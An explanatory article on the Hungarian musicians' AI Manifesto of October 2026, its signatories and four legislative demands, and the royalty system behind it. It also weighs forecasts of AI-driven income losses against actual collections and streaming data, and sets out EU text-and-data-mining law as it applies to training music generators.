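# The Artisjus AI Manifesto: Hungarian musicians' call for laws on generative AI

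## What does the manifesto say, and who is behind it?

The AI Manifesto, subtitled "Together for Human Value" (*Együtt az emberi értékért*), is a public appeal by Hungarian songwriters and performers for laws on generative AI, meaning AI that produces new text, images or sound after learning patterns from existing material. Artisjus and EJI (Előadóművészi Jogvédő Iroda) published it together on 8 October 2026, songwriters' day in Hungary. Artisjus licenses musical works and collects royalties (payments for the use of works, performances or recordings) for composers and lyricists, and EJI collects royalties for performers. The first 33 signatories include some of the country's best-known musicians. They want immediate legislation on four points: permission for training AI on music, imitation of named artists, income from AI-generated music, and transparency for listeners.

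In June, Artisjus's lawyer had already called AI one of the most urgent issues in Hungarian musical life, according to Népszava's *Robotok, jogdíjak, dadaisták* (2026). In August, ProArt, a copyright alliance that includes Artisjus and EJI, forecast that AI could cost Hungarian music up to 12 billion forints in royalties between 2025 and 2028. Ancsy (2026), in *ProArt*, reported the figure from the alliance's press material.

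### The signatories

János Bródy, born in 1946, wrote lyrics for Illés, the leading Hungarian beat group of the 1960s, and later for the rock opera *István, a király*. He was also president of Artisjus, one of the manifesto's initiators, for 12 years, as HWSW's *A zenegép ügyesen koppintott* (2026) pointed out the day after the manifesto was published. András Lovasi, a generation younger, was the singer and lyricist of Kispál és a Borz, an alternative rock band from Pécs, and now leads the band Kiscsillag.

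The other names come from most genres of Hungarian music. Ancsy (2026), in *A GenAI káros hatásaival szembeni törvényalkotást sürgetnek dalszerzők*, printed all 33 from a report by the national news agency MTI. Tibor Kiss of Quimby, Zoltán Beck of 30Y and Krisztián Szűcs of Heaven Street Seven belong to the same alternative scene as Lovasi. Mariann Falusi is half of the pop duo Pa-Dö-Dö, Vera Tóth became famous by winning a television talent show, and Joe Rudán sings heavy metal. Péter Sárik is a jazz pianist, and Tibor Tátrai is a blues and rock guitarist. Máté Hollós and László Tihanyi compose contemporary classical music, which has small audiences and where generative AI is a much less obvious commercial threat than in pop.

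András Szinger, director-general of Artisjus, and László Gyimesi, president of EJI, also signed. Another signatory, Alajos Németh, has the same name as the Artisjus president listed in SZTNH's *ARTISJUS* (2026), an entry in the Hungarian Intellectual Property Office's official register. The signatories therefore include both artists speaking for themselves and people whose job is to collect royalties for artists. That is normal for an industry appeal, but it is a reason to check the claims of harm against figures from other sources where they exist.

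Some famous musicians are missing from the first list of 33 names. HWSW named the composer Gábor Presser, the singer Ákos and the rapper Majka, but didn't say why they were absent. Their absence is weak evidence that they disagree with the manifesto, since organisers draw up such lists from the people they can reach in time.

More than 1,000 musicians signed within 24 hours, according to F. Tóth (2026) in *Az ügy sürgős, 24 óra alatt ezernél is több zenész írta alá*. Signing stayed open, and on 12 October PCWPlus' *AI manifesztót tett közzé az Artisjus* (2026) reported that anyone could join by adding a signature. A thousand signatures would equal about one in twenty of Artisjus' more than 20,000 members and clients. The comparison is rough, because some signatories will be performers who write no songs and have no dealings with Artisjus.

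### What a music generator does

The signatories' demands concern music generators, services such as Suno and Udio that turn a written request into a finished song, usually with vocals. These services run on neural networks, programs with a very large number of adjustable values. In training, the developer feeds the network many recordings with descriptions, and an automatic procedure adjusts the values until the network can predict how music matching a description continues, or can rebuild it from noise. When a user asks for a slow rock ballad about a railway station, the network uses those values to produce new audio, normally without copying any whole recording. Developers therefore need other people's recordings for training, but any resemblance to a particular artist appears only in the songs the service produces.

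### The text

The manifesto opens with a pun on the Hungarian word *mi*, which means "we" and, in capitals, is also the abbreviation of *mesterséges intelligencia*, artificial intelligence. It begins, "WE, who are people and not the abbreviation of artificial intelligence". The complaints and demands that follow use the English abbreviations "AI" and "GenAI" instead of "MI". HWSW found the opening rather dramatic, but mild compared with the now mainstream warnings that AI might endanger the human species.

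The signatories do not object to AI as such. They say they fear it will stop being a helpful tool and become a dominant force able to attack the essence of human culture. They then make four complaints in one long sentence, which Oláh (2026) quoted in full in *Riadót fújtak a magyar sztárzenészek, üzentek a döntéshozóknak*.

The manifesto's first complaint is that AI-generated works are watering down human culture. This is more a value judgement than a measurable claim, since counting AI-generated songs wouldn't show whether they make culture poorer.

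The second complaint is about trust. The signatories argue that generators imitate so well that they are quickly making the relationship between artist and audience less authentic. A case of this kind had already occurred in Hungary in the summer of 2025, when two albums appeared on Spotify under the name of the disbanded group Kistehén without its members' knowledge. Népszava reported that AI had very probably produced the sound.

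The Artisjus AI Manifesto also objects to the use of "human knowledge and works" without permission from songwriters and performers. The law treats knowledge and works differently. A song is somebody's property while its copyright lasts, but nobody owns musical knowledge, such as how a blues progression works or what makes a chorus sound like the 1980s, and human musicians borrow it all the time. How much of the complaint holds in law depends on whether training counts as copying songs or as learning from them.

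The manifesto's last complaint is that AI-generated songs endanger musicians' livelihoods by flooding the channels through which music reaches listeners. This is the most practical of the four complaints and the easiest to test, since there are records of royalties and fees.

Before turning to remedies, the signatories address what a country of fewer than ten million people can do about services run from abroad. They concede that global players control the process but maintain that Hungary can still deal with the harmful effects at national level. They offer no argument for this claim, which matters because much of the copyright law that would apply is European Union law. Their four demands are listed below in their original order.

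1. Nobody should train a music generator without the permission of songwriters and performers.
2. Music generators should not imitate a named songwriter or performer without that artist's permission.
3. The lawful use of AI-generated music should provide a fair system of income for songwriters and performers as well.
4. Songwriters, performers and the public should be able to tell whether they are hearing a recording made with real human participation or only an imitation.

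The demands do not amount to a ban. The third implies that people will go on using AI-generated music lawfully and, with the words "as well", that somebody else is already earning from it. No demand would limit the quantity of generated music, so none directly addresses dilution, the first complaint in the text. Requiring permission and payment might reduce that quantity by making generators more expensive to run, but only as a side effect.

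The wording is unclear in several places. In the second demand, a "named" artist could mean one whose name the user types into the request, or any artist whom listeners would recognise in the result. The demand also covers songwriters, who may not sing on their own records, so it has to apply to imitating a way of writing as well as cloning voices. The fourth demand divides recordings into human work and imitation, but many fall in between, such as a song with a human lyric and vocal over a generated backing track. The demands do not specify payment rates, penalties or an authority to enforce them. They are aims for a legislator, and the two organisations said they would send the text and the signatures to decision-makers.

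All four demands mention songwriters and performers, but none mentions record labels, even though labels own most commercial recordings and AI generators learn from recordings. The labels' society, MAHASZ, is not among the initiators.

### The two organisations

Artisjus and EJI are collective management organisations, which license the rights of many creators together and share out the money. There are too many songwriters, and too many radio stations, bars and streaming services, for them all to find and negotiate with each other. Artisjus (2015) tells new members in a booklet that even if authors could license each use themselves, they could not get a fair price from large users on their own.

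Composers, lyricists and publishers, including Béla Bartók, founded the predecessor of Artisjus in 1907. The communist state nationalised it in 1952, and in 1996 collective management returned to authors, organised as an association. Every four years, members elect a 33-seat assembly of delegates, which decides how to divide the money. The elected bodies always include equal numbers of popular and classical composers, which may help explain why both are among the signatories.

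Artisjus's legal reach extends beyond its members. It is registered as a representative organisation with "extended effect" for several kinds of use, including the re-recording of published songs. Under this type of arrangement, a licence covers the whole repertoire, including works by authors who never joined, unless they opt out. A radio station or record company can therefore deal with a single office.

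EJI began inside the trade union movement. According to SZTNH's *EJI* (2026), it was the rights office of the Federation of Art Trade Unions until 2013 and has operated under its own name since then. It still acts partly like a union. Ancsy's *Az előadóművészek jogait csorbító kormányzati intézkedések felülvizsgálatát kéri az EJI* (2026) reports on its 40th anniversary event in November 2026, where its director, Pál Tomori, listed past campaigns against the planned abolition of repeat fees and against the state's diversion of levies on blank media. He also listed a lawsuit that EJI and the other societies had won against the justice minister over inflation-linked tariffs. Both organisations are therefore used to appealing to the legislature.

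### Three rights in one recording

Two societies issued the manifesto because a recorded song is covered by several separate rights. The composer and the lyricist hold the author's right, which is copyright in the song's melody, harmony and words, whoever sings it. The singer and the musicians hold a right in their performance. The producer, which in law means the person or company that organised and paid for the recording, holds a right in the recording. Lawyers call the performer's and the producer's rights neighbouring rights because they sit beside the author's right.

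For example, if a band records a cover of a Bródy song and a radio station plays it, Bródy is paid as the author and the band as the performer. The musicians on the original record earn nothing from that play.

The same person can hold all three rights. Artisjus advises songwriters who also perform to register with both Artisjus and EJI. Bands increasingly pay for their own studio time, which makes them the producers of their recordings, and Artisjus tells those bands to register with MAHASZ too.

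A developer who copies a commercial recording to train a music generator copies all three layers at once. A demand that developers get permission only from songwriters would leave the performance uncovered, and vice versa.

### From a radio play to a payment

Artisjus' *Zenei jogdíjfelosztás* (2015), a guide the society has since updated with figures for 2019, explains that radio and television stations pay a percentage of their revenue, whatever they play. Musicians often ask how many forints a radio station pays to play a song once, but there is no fixed price, and the amount is known only when Artisjus divides the money.

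To divide it, Artisjus must know what went on air. A station's computer logs every second of the programme, and the station sends Artisjus the data. For stations that send no data, Artisjus has since 2012 used audio fingerprinting, software that recognises a song from its sound. Software or staff then match each play to a work in the society's database. A song earns its authors nothing until they register it.

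Each play next receives a number of points, which depends on the length of the piece, its genre and the way the station used it: as a song in its own right, for example, or as a signature tune, background or advertising music. Artisjus multiplies the points by a factor that is higher for stations that pay in more. If F is the fund for the year, p the points of a play and m the station's factor, the play earns

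F × (p × m) ÷ (the sum of p × m over all plays).

Suppose, for example, that the fund holds 1 million forints, a minute of music is worth one point, and the year contains three plays: a four-minute song on a large station with a factor of 3, the same song on a small station with a factor of 1, and a two-minute song on the small station. The weighted points are 12, 4 and 2, for a total of 18, so the plays earn about 667,000, 222,000 and 111,000 forints. A fourth play would lower all three sums unless it also brought money into the fund. Artisjus makes the real calculation once a year and pays out in May for the previous year.

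That covers the songwriter's share. The station also owes a neighbouring-rights payment for playing commercially released recordings. The two other societies, EJI and MAHASZ, set the terms together; the 2021 version is their *Az Előadóművészi Jogvédő Iroda Egyesület (EJI) és a Magyar Hangfelvétel-kiadók Szövetsége* (2020). The performers get their part through EJI and the label through MAHASZ.

Concert organisers normally pay Artisjus 9 per cent of their revenue before VAT, and for popular music the money goes to the songwriters whose work was played that night. Subscription streaming services pay according to each song's share of total plays. More than 30,000 restaurants, shops and hotels pay fixed fees that depend on factors such as size and opening hours, and mostly nobody records which songs they play. Artisjus divides that money using data from other sources. In 2020 it based 41 per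 cent of the split on recordings licensed, 28 per cent on live performances, 25 per cent on radio and 6 per cent on television. If cafés switched to AI-generated background music and stopped paying, songwriters would bear the loss in those proportions, including many whose songs no café had ever played.

The system assumes there is a human author to pay. Artisjus treats authorship as a question of fact, and the author is whoever contributed creatively to the work. If a generator produced a song and no person contributed creatively, there is no author to register and nobody for Artisjus to pay. The third demand is meant to close this gap.

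Artisjus and EJI distribute large sums in total, but most recipients get little. In 2019 Artisjus distributed 9.28 billion forints, then about 28.5 million euros, of which 54 per cent went to Hungarian authors. About 13,800 Hungarian authors were paid, but only 4,300 of them received 60,000 forints (roughly 185 euros) or more for the year. EJI's payments are smaller still. Tomori said in November 2026 that the society had paid nearly 2.5 billion forints that year to about 160,000 Hungarian and foreign performers, an average of around 15,600 forints (a little over 40 euros) each. Averages like this combine a few people who earn a great deal with many who earn almost nothing. Most of these musicians cannot have been living on royalties from the two societies before AI generators arrived, and would have depended on concerts, teaching, commissions or another job.

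## How much income is AI-generated music taking from musicians?

The manifesto's signatories write, in the text that Ancsy printed, that they already feel the effects of AI-generated music in their daily lives. Musicians lose income when somebody who would have paid for human music uses generated music instead. Artisjus lawyer Péter Benjámin Tóth told Népszava in June 2026 that the trouble begins when an event organiser, the head of a television channel or a film director works out how much they could save, since in many cases generated music carries no royalty. It is also quicker to get and can fit a very specific need. Tóth does not think individual listeners are the main danger.

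How much a user saves with AI-generated music depends on how they pay for music. A film director who uses it instead of hiring a composer saves the fee immediately, and the composer also loses royalties from later broadcasts. A café that pays a fixed fee saves nothing by adding a few generated tracks to its playlist, but it might save the whole fee by playing only generated music.

A radio station that pays a percentage of its revenue would owe the same amount if it replaced one song in ten with AI-generated music. Artisjus divides the money among registered works, so the remaining songs would each earn slightly more. Songwriters as a group would lose income only if the station stopped playing their music altogether or negotiated a lower rate.

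On subscription streaming services, a generated track takes money from other musicians even when nobody cancels a licence, because whoever uploaded it collects a share of the revenue for its plays, as a band would.

Tóth sees the greatest risk in functional music, meaning music bought for a purpose: film and television scores, music for radio programmes and advertisements, and background music. A producer who needs background music for an advertisement seldom cares who wrote it. AI-generated music was already used this way at the Winter Olympics in February 2026, when the Czech ice dancers Kateřina Mrázková and Daniel Mrázek skated their rhythm dance to it, as the competition rules allowed. Tóth worries least about star performers, and thinks the flood of synthetic music may revive personal ties between artists and fans.

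However, users have not switched to AI-generated music in large numbers. Tóth finds this harder to explain, but suggests that legal uncertainty is probably holding them back. If so, a law that settled the legal position without requiring payment could increase musicians' losses, because it would remove cautious broadcasters' reason to hesitate.

### The ProArt forecast

The forecast for Hungary comes from ProArt's music industry report for 2025/2026, published on 12 August 2026. The alliance commissioned the report, and Whitereport prepared the analysis. According to Ancsy, Whitereport used data from Artisjus, EJI and MAHASZ, international market data, and 16 in-depth interviews with people in the industry.

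Whitereport estimates that generative AI could cost the three societies 19 per cent of their royalty income in 2028, or 5.8 to 6 billion forints. Losses from 2025 to 2028 could total as much as 12 billion forints. Whitereport expects background music, production music (ready-made tracks sold for films, programmes and advertising) and streaming to suffer most. ProArt compares these losses with the multibillion-dollar valuations of Suno and Udio and calls the difference a new "value gap", because the companies trained their generators partly on Hungarian music and Hungarian musicians receive none of the subscription money.

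If the forecast loss of 5.8 to 6 billion forints in 2028 is 19 per cent of the total, the total is about 31 billion. Half of the four-year loss of 12 billion falls in 2028 alone. If the loss grew at a steady rate, it would rise by about 84 per cent a year, from roughly 1 billion forints in 2025 to 1.8 billion in 2026, 3.3 billion in 2027 and 6 billion in 2028. Whitereport may have assumed a less even path, so these yearly figures are only an illustration. But unless the loss shrinks in some year, about two thirds or more of the 12 billion must fall in 2027 and 2028, which are still to come.

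ProArt's press summary gives no baseline for the 19 per cent loss. It could be a fall from present royalties, in which case the societies would collect about 25 billion forints in 2028 instead of 31 billion, and musicians would see their payments drop. Or it could be a shortfall against what the societies would have collected if music generators did not exist. Royalties could then rise every year until 2028 and the forecast could still be right, although nobody could check it directly.

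The societies' accounts narrow this down a little. Artisjus collected 20.75 billion forints in 2025 for the rights holders it represents directly, according to its *Business Report on the Year Ending on 31 December 2025* (2026). EJI's royalties and copying levies for the same year add up to about 4.2 billion in its annual accounts, *Éves beszámoló és közhasznúsági melléklet* (2026). The two total nearly 25 billion, so MAHASZ would have to contribute about 6 billion to reach the implied base of 31 billion. If MAHASZ took in roughly as much as EJI, which is a guess, the three societies collected about 29 billion in 2025. The implied base would then be slightly above their 2025 income and well below what they would collect in 2028 if that income kept growing by 10 per cent a year.

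### The international forecasts

ProArt points out that international studies also predict heavy losses, of 23 to 30 per cent worldwide by 2028. The best known is a 2024 study by the consultancy PMP Strategy for CISAC, the world confederation of authors' societies. It put 24 per cent of music creators' income at risk by 2028, about 4 billion euros in that year. Complete Music Update pointed out that "music creators" here means songwriters, and that performers would have separate losses on recordings. ProArt's 19 per cent, by contrast, covers songwriters, performers and record companies together.

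PMP Strategy based its result on estimates of how much of each market generated music would take. Side-Line's *Generative AI to slash creators’ earnings by €22B by 2028* reported that these were about 20 per cent of streaming revenue and about 60 per cent of the revenue of music libraries, the companies that sell production music. PMP Strategy put the loss to music creators at 10 billion euros over five years. CISAC projected that the generated music would be worth 16 billion euros a year by 2028. The weak point in such a calculation is the estimate of how much generated music replaces music that someone would have paid for. Songwriters lose a fee if a shopkeeper swaps a licensed playlist for a generated one, but they lose no commission if a teenager makes a joke song for a friend's birthday, even if the teenager pays for a subscription to the generator.

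PMP Strategy's estimated loss of four billion euros, or 24 per cent, implies a total income of about 16.7 billion. But collecting societies worldwide collected only 13.97 billion euros in 2024 for creators of every kind, including film-makers, writers and visual artists (CISAC, 2025). PMP Strategy must have counted income that does not pass through the societies, or compared 2028 with a larger future income, or both. To the extent that it used a larger future income, part of the "loss" is expected growth that does not happen.

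In an earlier study, from January 2024, the research firm Goldmedia estimated that about 950 million euros in royalties would be at risk in Germany and France in 2028 if creators got no share of AI revenue, according to a summary by GEMA (2024). Goldmedia did the study for GEMA and Sacem, the German and French counterparts of Artisjus, and both societies want creators to receive such a share.

According to GEMA, Goldmedia combined a market analysis and expert interviews with a survey of more than 15,000 members of the two societies. One in three already used AI, most heavily in electronic music, rap and advertising music. The survey covered only what musicians do and think, so it cannot be used to predict how many advertisers will have stopped hiring composers by 2028. Goldmedia built its projection of the market's growth, from about 300 million dollars in 2023 to 3.1 billion in 2028, on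 estimates from other research firms, so some of the uncertainty comes from those estimates.

These predictions have since spread widely. In February 2026, UN News' *Artists face steep income decline due to AI, UNESCO finds* reported a UNESCO warning of significant income losses for artists by 2028. Despite the word "finds" in the headline, the losses in the UNESCO report are also projections.

### What the societies have actually collected

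Royalty accounts for 2025 show income rising, in a year for which ProArt's four-year total already includes some loss. Artisjus collected 33.4 billion forints, 12 per cent more than in 2024. That total includes 11.6 billion for other Hungarian societies, among them EJI and MAHASZ, and about 1 billion for foreign broadcasters. The main sources of the money were these:

| Artisjus collections, billion forints | 2024 | 2025 | Change |
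|---|---|---|---|
| Concerts and music played in public places | 7.60 | 9.00 | +18.5% |
| Broadcasting and cable television | 8.28 | 8.76 | +5.9% |
| Levies on phones, memory cards and similar devices | 9.45 | 11.21 | +18.5% |
| Online | 2.06 | 2.21 | +7.3% |
| Everything, including smaller sources | 29.95 | 33.42 | +12% |

Tóth and ProArt both consider recorded music in shops, restaurants and other public places one of the uses most exposed to AI. Income from it grew by 10.4 per cent, but this is weaker evidence against a loss than it seems. Users pay fixed sums for this music, and the societies won a court case over tariffs, which allowed Artisjus to raise those sums for inflation in 2025. Income could therefore have grown even if the number of customers fell.

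Artisjus reports that the number of shops keeps declining, but attributes this to the move to online retail. More users were reluctant to pay than before, although well over 90 per cent still paid voluntarily.

Artisjus writes elsewhere in the same business report, in a passage about a legislative proposal, that generators are "cannibalising" the markets for music. But when it comments on each source of income, it does not attribute any fall to AI. For example, it attributes a drop in some online royalties to a 25 per cent French withholding tax on money it receives through Sacem. For 2026, Artisjus budgeted for a net royalty income of 28.1 billion forints, slightly more than the roughly 27.6 billion left after operating costs in 2025.

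The table also shows how large a loss ProArt forecasts. A third of the money Artisjus collected in 2025 came from levies on phones, memory cards and similar devices. Buyers pay these levies whatever music they play on the device. If levies make up a similar share of ProArt's base and hold steady, all other royalties together would have to fall by almost 29 per cent to produce an overall loss of 19 per cent. Those other royalties include concert income, which rose by 16.4 per cent in 2025 and which a music generator can hardly replace, so royalties from background music, broadcasting and streaming would have to fall even further.

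EJI's total income, including interest and some bookkeeping items, also rose, from 4.27 billion forints to 4.72 billion. After handling costs were deducted, royalties for playing recordings in public other than on radio and television rose by about a third, from 478 million to 643 million. But royalties for on-demand use, which includes streaming, fell from about 254 million to 208 million. EJI gives no reason for this in its income statement, and a one-year fall in a small, irregular source of income is too little evidence to blame AI.

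In July 2026 EJI began paying out 2.3 billion forints to performers, 10 per cent more than a year earlier. *Idén 2,3 milliárd forint jogdíjat fizet ki az EJI* (Ancsy, 2026) reports that the society attributed the rise to inflation, late payments by some users and cheaper processing. More than 1.3 billion forints came from radio and television, nearly 600 million from Spotify and Deezer, and only about 130 million from background music. If all shops and hotels switched to generated music, most performers would notice little difference in their EJI payment. About 150,000 of them could expect less than 50,000 forints in any case.

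Figures from abroad show a similar pattern. *Music matters* (Hodge, 2026) reports that record companies' worldwide revenue grew by 6.4 per cent in 2025 to 31.7 billion dollars, the eleventh annual increase in a row. GEMA also reported good results for the year, but said that income from the advertising market had declined. One would expect AI-generated music to replace musicians' work early in advertising, but a weak economy also affects advertising early, and GEMA described 2025 as a difficult year for the economy as a whole. In *Welcome Message*, GEMA's head, Holzmueller, listed generative AI among several pressures, including competition and tight budgets, but acknowledged that revenues were rising.

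These totals don't capture every kind of loss. A composer who used to write jingles earned a fee from the advertising agency as well as royalties, and the fee never passed through Artisjus. If a studio stops booking session musicians, their lost fees don't appear in the totals either. If generators have taken such work, what the signatories say about their daily lives could be true even while their societies report record income.

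### How much music is flooding in?

The signatories' complaint about flooded channels is easier to test, because several companies now count AI-generated tracks. Deezer's *AI music has surpassed 50% of new music uploads* (2026) reports that the French streaming service received about 90,000 fully AI-generated tracks a day in June 2026, and that on peak days they made up more than half of new uploads. The Next Web (2026) traced AI tracks' share of new uploads from about 10 per cent in January 2025, when Deezer started counting, to 34 per cent that November and 44 per cent in April 2026. Wendel's *AI music toggle lets users filter content* (2026) announced that Deezer had detected more than 42 million such tracks by October.

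A second count comes from SubmitHub, a platform through which musicians send their songs to playlists and blogs. It ran more than a million pieces of music from July 2026 through its own detector, SH Labs. Simpson reports in *Nearly 40% of music released last month used AI* that 23.2 per cent of the tracks were fully AI-generated and another 15.3 per cent contained AI-generated audio that people had modified or processed. The total, 38.5 per cent, is the source of the "40 per cent" in the headlines. The title of Nguyen (2026), *Study shows 40% of music released in July was AI generated*, overstates the result because it counts a human producer's track with some generated audio as a generated song. Euronews' *Alarming study reveals that almost 40 per cent of music released globally* (2026) more accurately says "used AI".

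The detector's accuracy is also in doubt. When SubmitHub asked artists whose music it had flagged in 2026, 31 per cent said they had used no AI tools. Simpson suggested that some are too ashamed to admit using them and that the software may have flagged others wrongly. If all of them were telling the truth, and the same rate held across the July releases, the share of those releases made with AI tools would drop from 38.5 to about 27 per cent.

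Deezer's figure for fully generated music is about twice SubmitHub's, but Deezer reported deliveries to a single service at their peak, while SubmitHub examined a sample of one month's releases worldwide. By either measure, the signatories are right that generated music is arriving in enormous quantities.

### How much of it do people hear?

AI-generated music is taking very little income from musicians so far. Deezer puts fully AI-generated music at between 1 and 3 per cent of plays. Advanced Television's *How the music Industry is battling AI music flood* reports that the consultancy OC&C found a share of under 1 per cent across streaming services. According to OC&C, the share is low because AI makes it easier to produce a song but no easier to get one heard, since streaming services, distributors and the big labels' marketing departments still decide what most people come across.

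Deezer has kept its figure down by leaving tracks it detects as AI-generated out of its recommendations and editorial playlists. A service that recommended such music freely could expect a higher share.

Much of even this small audience is fake. Deezer judged up to 85 per cent of the plays of fully AI-generated tracks in 2025 to be fraudulent, against 8 per cent of plays in its whole catalogue. The Next Web described how a fraudster generates thousands of songs, uploads them in bulk and pays for bots to play them. Each track gets too few plays to attract attention, but all of them are paid from the same pot of money as real musicians. AI makes it cheap to produce that many songs. Deezer says it removes fraudulent plays before dividing the money, and that the effect on human artists' royalties is therefore minimal on its service.

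Real listeners do come across some of these tracks. *Deezer-Ipsos Survey* (Wendel, November 2026) reported from Deezer's internal data that 57 per cent of people had fully AI-generated music in their playlists, while 74 per cent of streaming users thought they had none. The 57 per cent figure is consistent with a listening share of 1 to 3 per cent if many people have saved one or two such songs and few play them often.

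These shares allow a rough estimate for Hungary. Subscription streaming brought the Hungarian recording industry 7.8 billion forints in 2025, according to XpatLoop's *Recording Industry in Hungary Reaches HUF 14 Billion in Revenue* (2026). If 1 to 3 per cent of plays went to generated tracks and the services paid out on all of them, the uploaders would take 78 to 234 million forints. If the services removed 85 per cent of those plays as fraudulent, the uploaders would take 12 to 35 million. Recordings by local musicians account for about a third of the industry's digital turnover, so Hungarian artists and their labels would bear perhaps a third of the loss in either case.

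For songwriters, 3 per cent of what Artisjus collected online in 2025 would be about 66 million forints. Deezer's worldwide data may not match Hungarian listening habits, but these sums are far below the forecast. If the loss ProArt forecasts grew steadily, it would already be near 1.8 billion forints in 2026.

The CISAC study's streaming projection would also require generated music to grow from at most 3 per cent of plays on Deezer in 2026 to about 20 per cent of streaming revenue in 2028, a rise of nearly seven times or more in two years. Uploads have grown about that fast, but listening has not. The projection for music libraries, 60 per cent by 2028, is harder to dismiss because their customers are professionals who want a suitable track at a low price, and streaming play counts don't show what they buy.

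### Does it matter who paid for the forecasts?

All three forecasts of royalty losses came from organisations that collect royalties or represent those that do. ProArt's members, CISAC's members, GEMA and Sacem would all benefit from a law that made AI companies pay, and alarming forecasts help them argue for one. ProArt published its forecast together with requests for prior consent to training, a share for creators and labelling on streaming platforms. The manifesto demanded much the same measures two months later. A sceptical legislator could reasonably treat the figures as part of a lobbying campaign.

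ProArt answers that Whitereport worked from actual market data from Hungary and abroad. That is a fair point about past income, because the societies know better than anybody what broadcasters and shops have paid them. But the forecasts depend on how many customers will switch by 2028, which the societies cannot learn from their records. CISAC can also point out that Deezer, which pays royalties instead of collecting them, took part in its study and still cites the result. Deezer has its own interest, though, because it sells its detection software to the rest of the industry.

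Analysts at the American bank Citi, whom the rights holders did not pay, examined how AI could affect AI music start-ups, the three major record companies and the streaming services. They concluded that, if left unchecked, AI is on balance a risk for the labels and an opportunity for the streaming services, partly because it could erode the value of the labels' rights. Their conclusion supports the direction of the ProArt and CISAC forecasts but does not confirm the figures of 19 and 24 per cent, and it concerns large companies rather than Hungarian songwriters.

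## Does training a music generator already require permission?

The manifesto's first demand is that nobody should train a music generator without permission from songwriters and performers. EU law, however, lets anyone with lawful access to a piece of music copy it for automated analysis unless a rights holder has objected beforehand. In November 2026 an adviser to the EU's highest court concluded that training an AI model generally falls under this rule. The judges have not yet ruled. A German court has already found that a model infringes copyright if it retains song lyrics and can reproduce them.

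### What a developer copies

Developers copy recordings several times before a music generator produces any songs. To train on a Quimby album, a company first downloads the audio files, which creates one set of copies. Its engineers create more when they cut the recordings into short segments, convert them into numbers and store them in a dataset. During training, computers repeatedly load those numbers into memory. Verfassungsblog (2025) describes a similar process for text and explains that such copying is generally illegal unless a specific exemption allows it.

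Copyright applies to training because training involves copying, even if it is also a form of learning. A 2001 EU directive gives authors, performers and record producers the right to authorise or prohibit copying of any kind, whether direct or indirect, temporary or permanent, whole or partial. A teenager who learns to write songs by listening to Quimby on the radio makes no copy and needs no permission, but a developer's computers have to copy the same songs to learn from them.

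The two later stages are harder to classify. A finished model consists of numbers adjusted during training, not audio files, and lawyers disagree about whether it contains copies of the music it was trained on. A generated song infringes copyright if it reproduces a recognisable, protected part of an existing one, but most generated songs probably don't.

### The two mining exceptions

The EU's 2019 copyright directive (2019/790) permits some copying for text and data mining, which it defines as any automated technique for analysing digital text and data to obtain information such as patterns, trends and correlations. Training a music generator fits that definition fairly well, because it means adjusting a network's values until the network can predict how a song continues. Hannes Snellman's *Text and Data Mining for AI Training* points out that the exception covers only copies made for the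 purpose of mining.

Article 3 lets research organisations and cultural heritage institutions, such as universities and libraries, copy works for scientific research if they have lawful access to them. Rights holders cannot opt out. A company that sells subscriptions to a music generator cannot rely on Article 3, but it may benefit from somebody else's research. In 2024 a Hamburg court ruled that the non-profit LAION could use the German version of the exception to compile a free dataset of image links and captions, even though commercial developers also used the dataset.

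Article 4 is the general exception and matters most for Suno and Udio. It allows anyone to copy works for mining, for any purpose including profit, on two conditions. The user must have lawful access, for example because the work is on a freely accessible web page, and the rights holders must not have reserved their rights. A developer that broke a streaming service's copy protection to get the files would have trouble meeting the first condition. In an American lawsuit in September 2025, major record companies accused Suno of doing this with YouTube.

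Hungary added these rules to its Copyright Act in 2021. Section 35/A makes copying for text and data mining a "free use", meaning the user needs no permission and pays nothing. The general exception has the same two conditions as Article 4, so a Hungarian songwriter who does nothing has, in effect, allowed mining.

| | Article 3 | Article 4 | The manifesto's first demand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who may copy | Research and heritage institutions | Anyone | Anyone with permission |
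| For what purpose | Scientific research | Any mining | Training a music generator |
| If rights holders object | Copying may continue | Copying needs a licence | No training |
| If rights holders stay silent | Copying may go ahead | Copying may go ahead | No training |

### How an opt-out works

A rights holder who wants to opt out under Article 4 must do so expressly and in an appropriate way. For works available online, that means using a machine-readable form. The most common tool is robots.txt, a text file in which a website's operator lists the pages that automated programs may or may not fetch.

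Robots.txt suits newspapers better than musicians. A newspaper runs the website that publishes its articles, but a songwriter's work is on Spotify, YouTube, lyrics sites and other people's channels, where the songwriter doesn't control the settings. Collecting societies can try to solve this by declaring a reservation for their whole repertoire. GEMA (2024) links to such a reservation in its AI charter. It is not clear whether Artisjus has made a similar one.

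Even if it has, a developer could dispute whether a notice on Artisjus's website counts as machine-readable when the developer's program collects the music from elsewhere. A related problem arose in the LAION case, where a photo agency's terms of use prohibited automated copying, but in ordinary English. The first court was inclined to accept this wording as machine-readable, since software can now interpret ordinary sentences. In December 2025 the appeal court held that the wording had not been machine-readable with the technology of 2021, when LAION made its copies.

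Opting out can also have drawbacks. Schrepel (2026) points out in *The first AI opinion and the bargaining position it assumes* that Google uses the same bots to index websites for search and to collect material for its chatbot, so a band that blocked them on its website might become harder to find for fans looking for concert dates. An objection also only works in advance. If a developer lawfully trained a model on a song in 2023, a reservation in 2026 does not remove what the model learned.

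An opt-out and prior consent differ mostly in how they treat people who never respond. Suppose a developer wants to use songs by 100 Hungarian bands, and 30 object in the correct form while the other 70 have never heard of the rule. Under an opt-out system, the developer may copy the music of those 70 and owes them nothing. Under the manifesto's rule, the developer would have to find all 100 bands and get their permission before copying their songs.

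The opt-out is somewhat stronger than this example suggests, because the exception must apply separately to the songwriter's, the performers' and the producer's rights in a recording. A valid objection from the songwriter alone should therefore make copying the recording unlawful, even if the singer and the label have not objected.

### The dolphins of Lake Balaton

The Court of Justice of the European Union must now decide, in a case from Hungary, whether the mining exception covers generative AI at all. Like Company, which runs several Hungarian news portals, sued Google before the Budapest Regional Court over the chatbot Gemini. *Google's Gemini can infringe press rights in 2 ways* (Rijo, 2026) describes the example the company relied on. In July 2023 its website balatonkornyeke.hu reported that the singer Kozsó wanted to bring freshwater dolphins to an aquarium at Lake Balaton. An unknown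 user later asked Gemini to summarise the article. Gemini described a special pool on the Tihany peninsula, gave its dimensions and reported criticism of the plan, none of which was in the article.

Like Company relies on a right that the 2019 directive gives press publishers over the online use of their publications, not on copyright in its articles. But the Hungarian court also asked about training in general, and the answers would matter to songwriters as much as to publishers. Mondaq's *CJEU to rule on AI chatbots and copyright in landmark case* lists the questions, which include whether training a language model is reproduction and, if so, whether the mining exception allows it.

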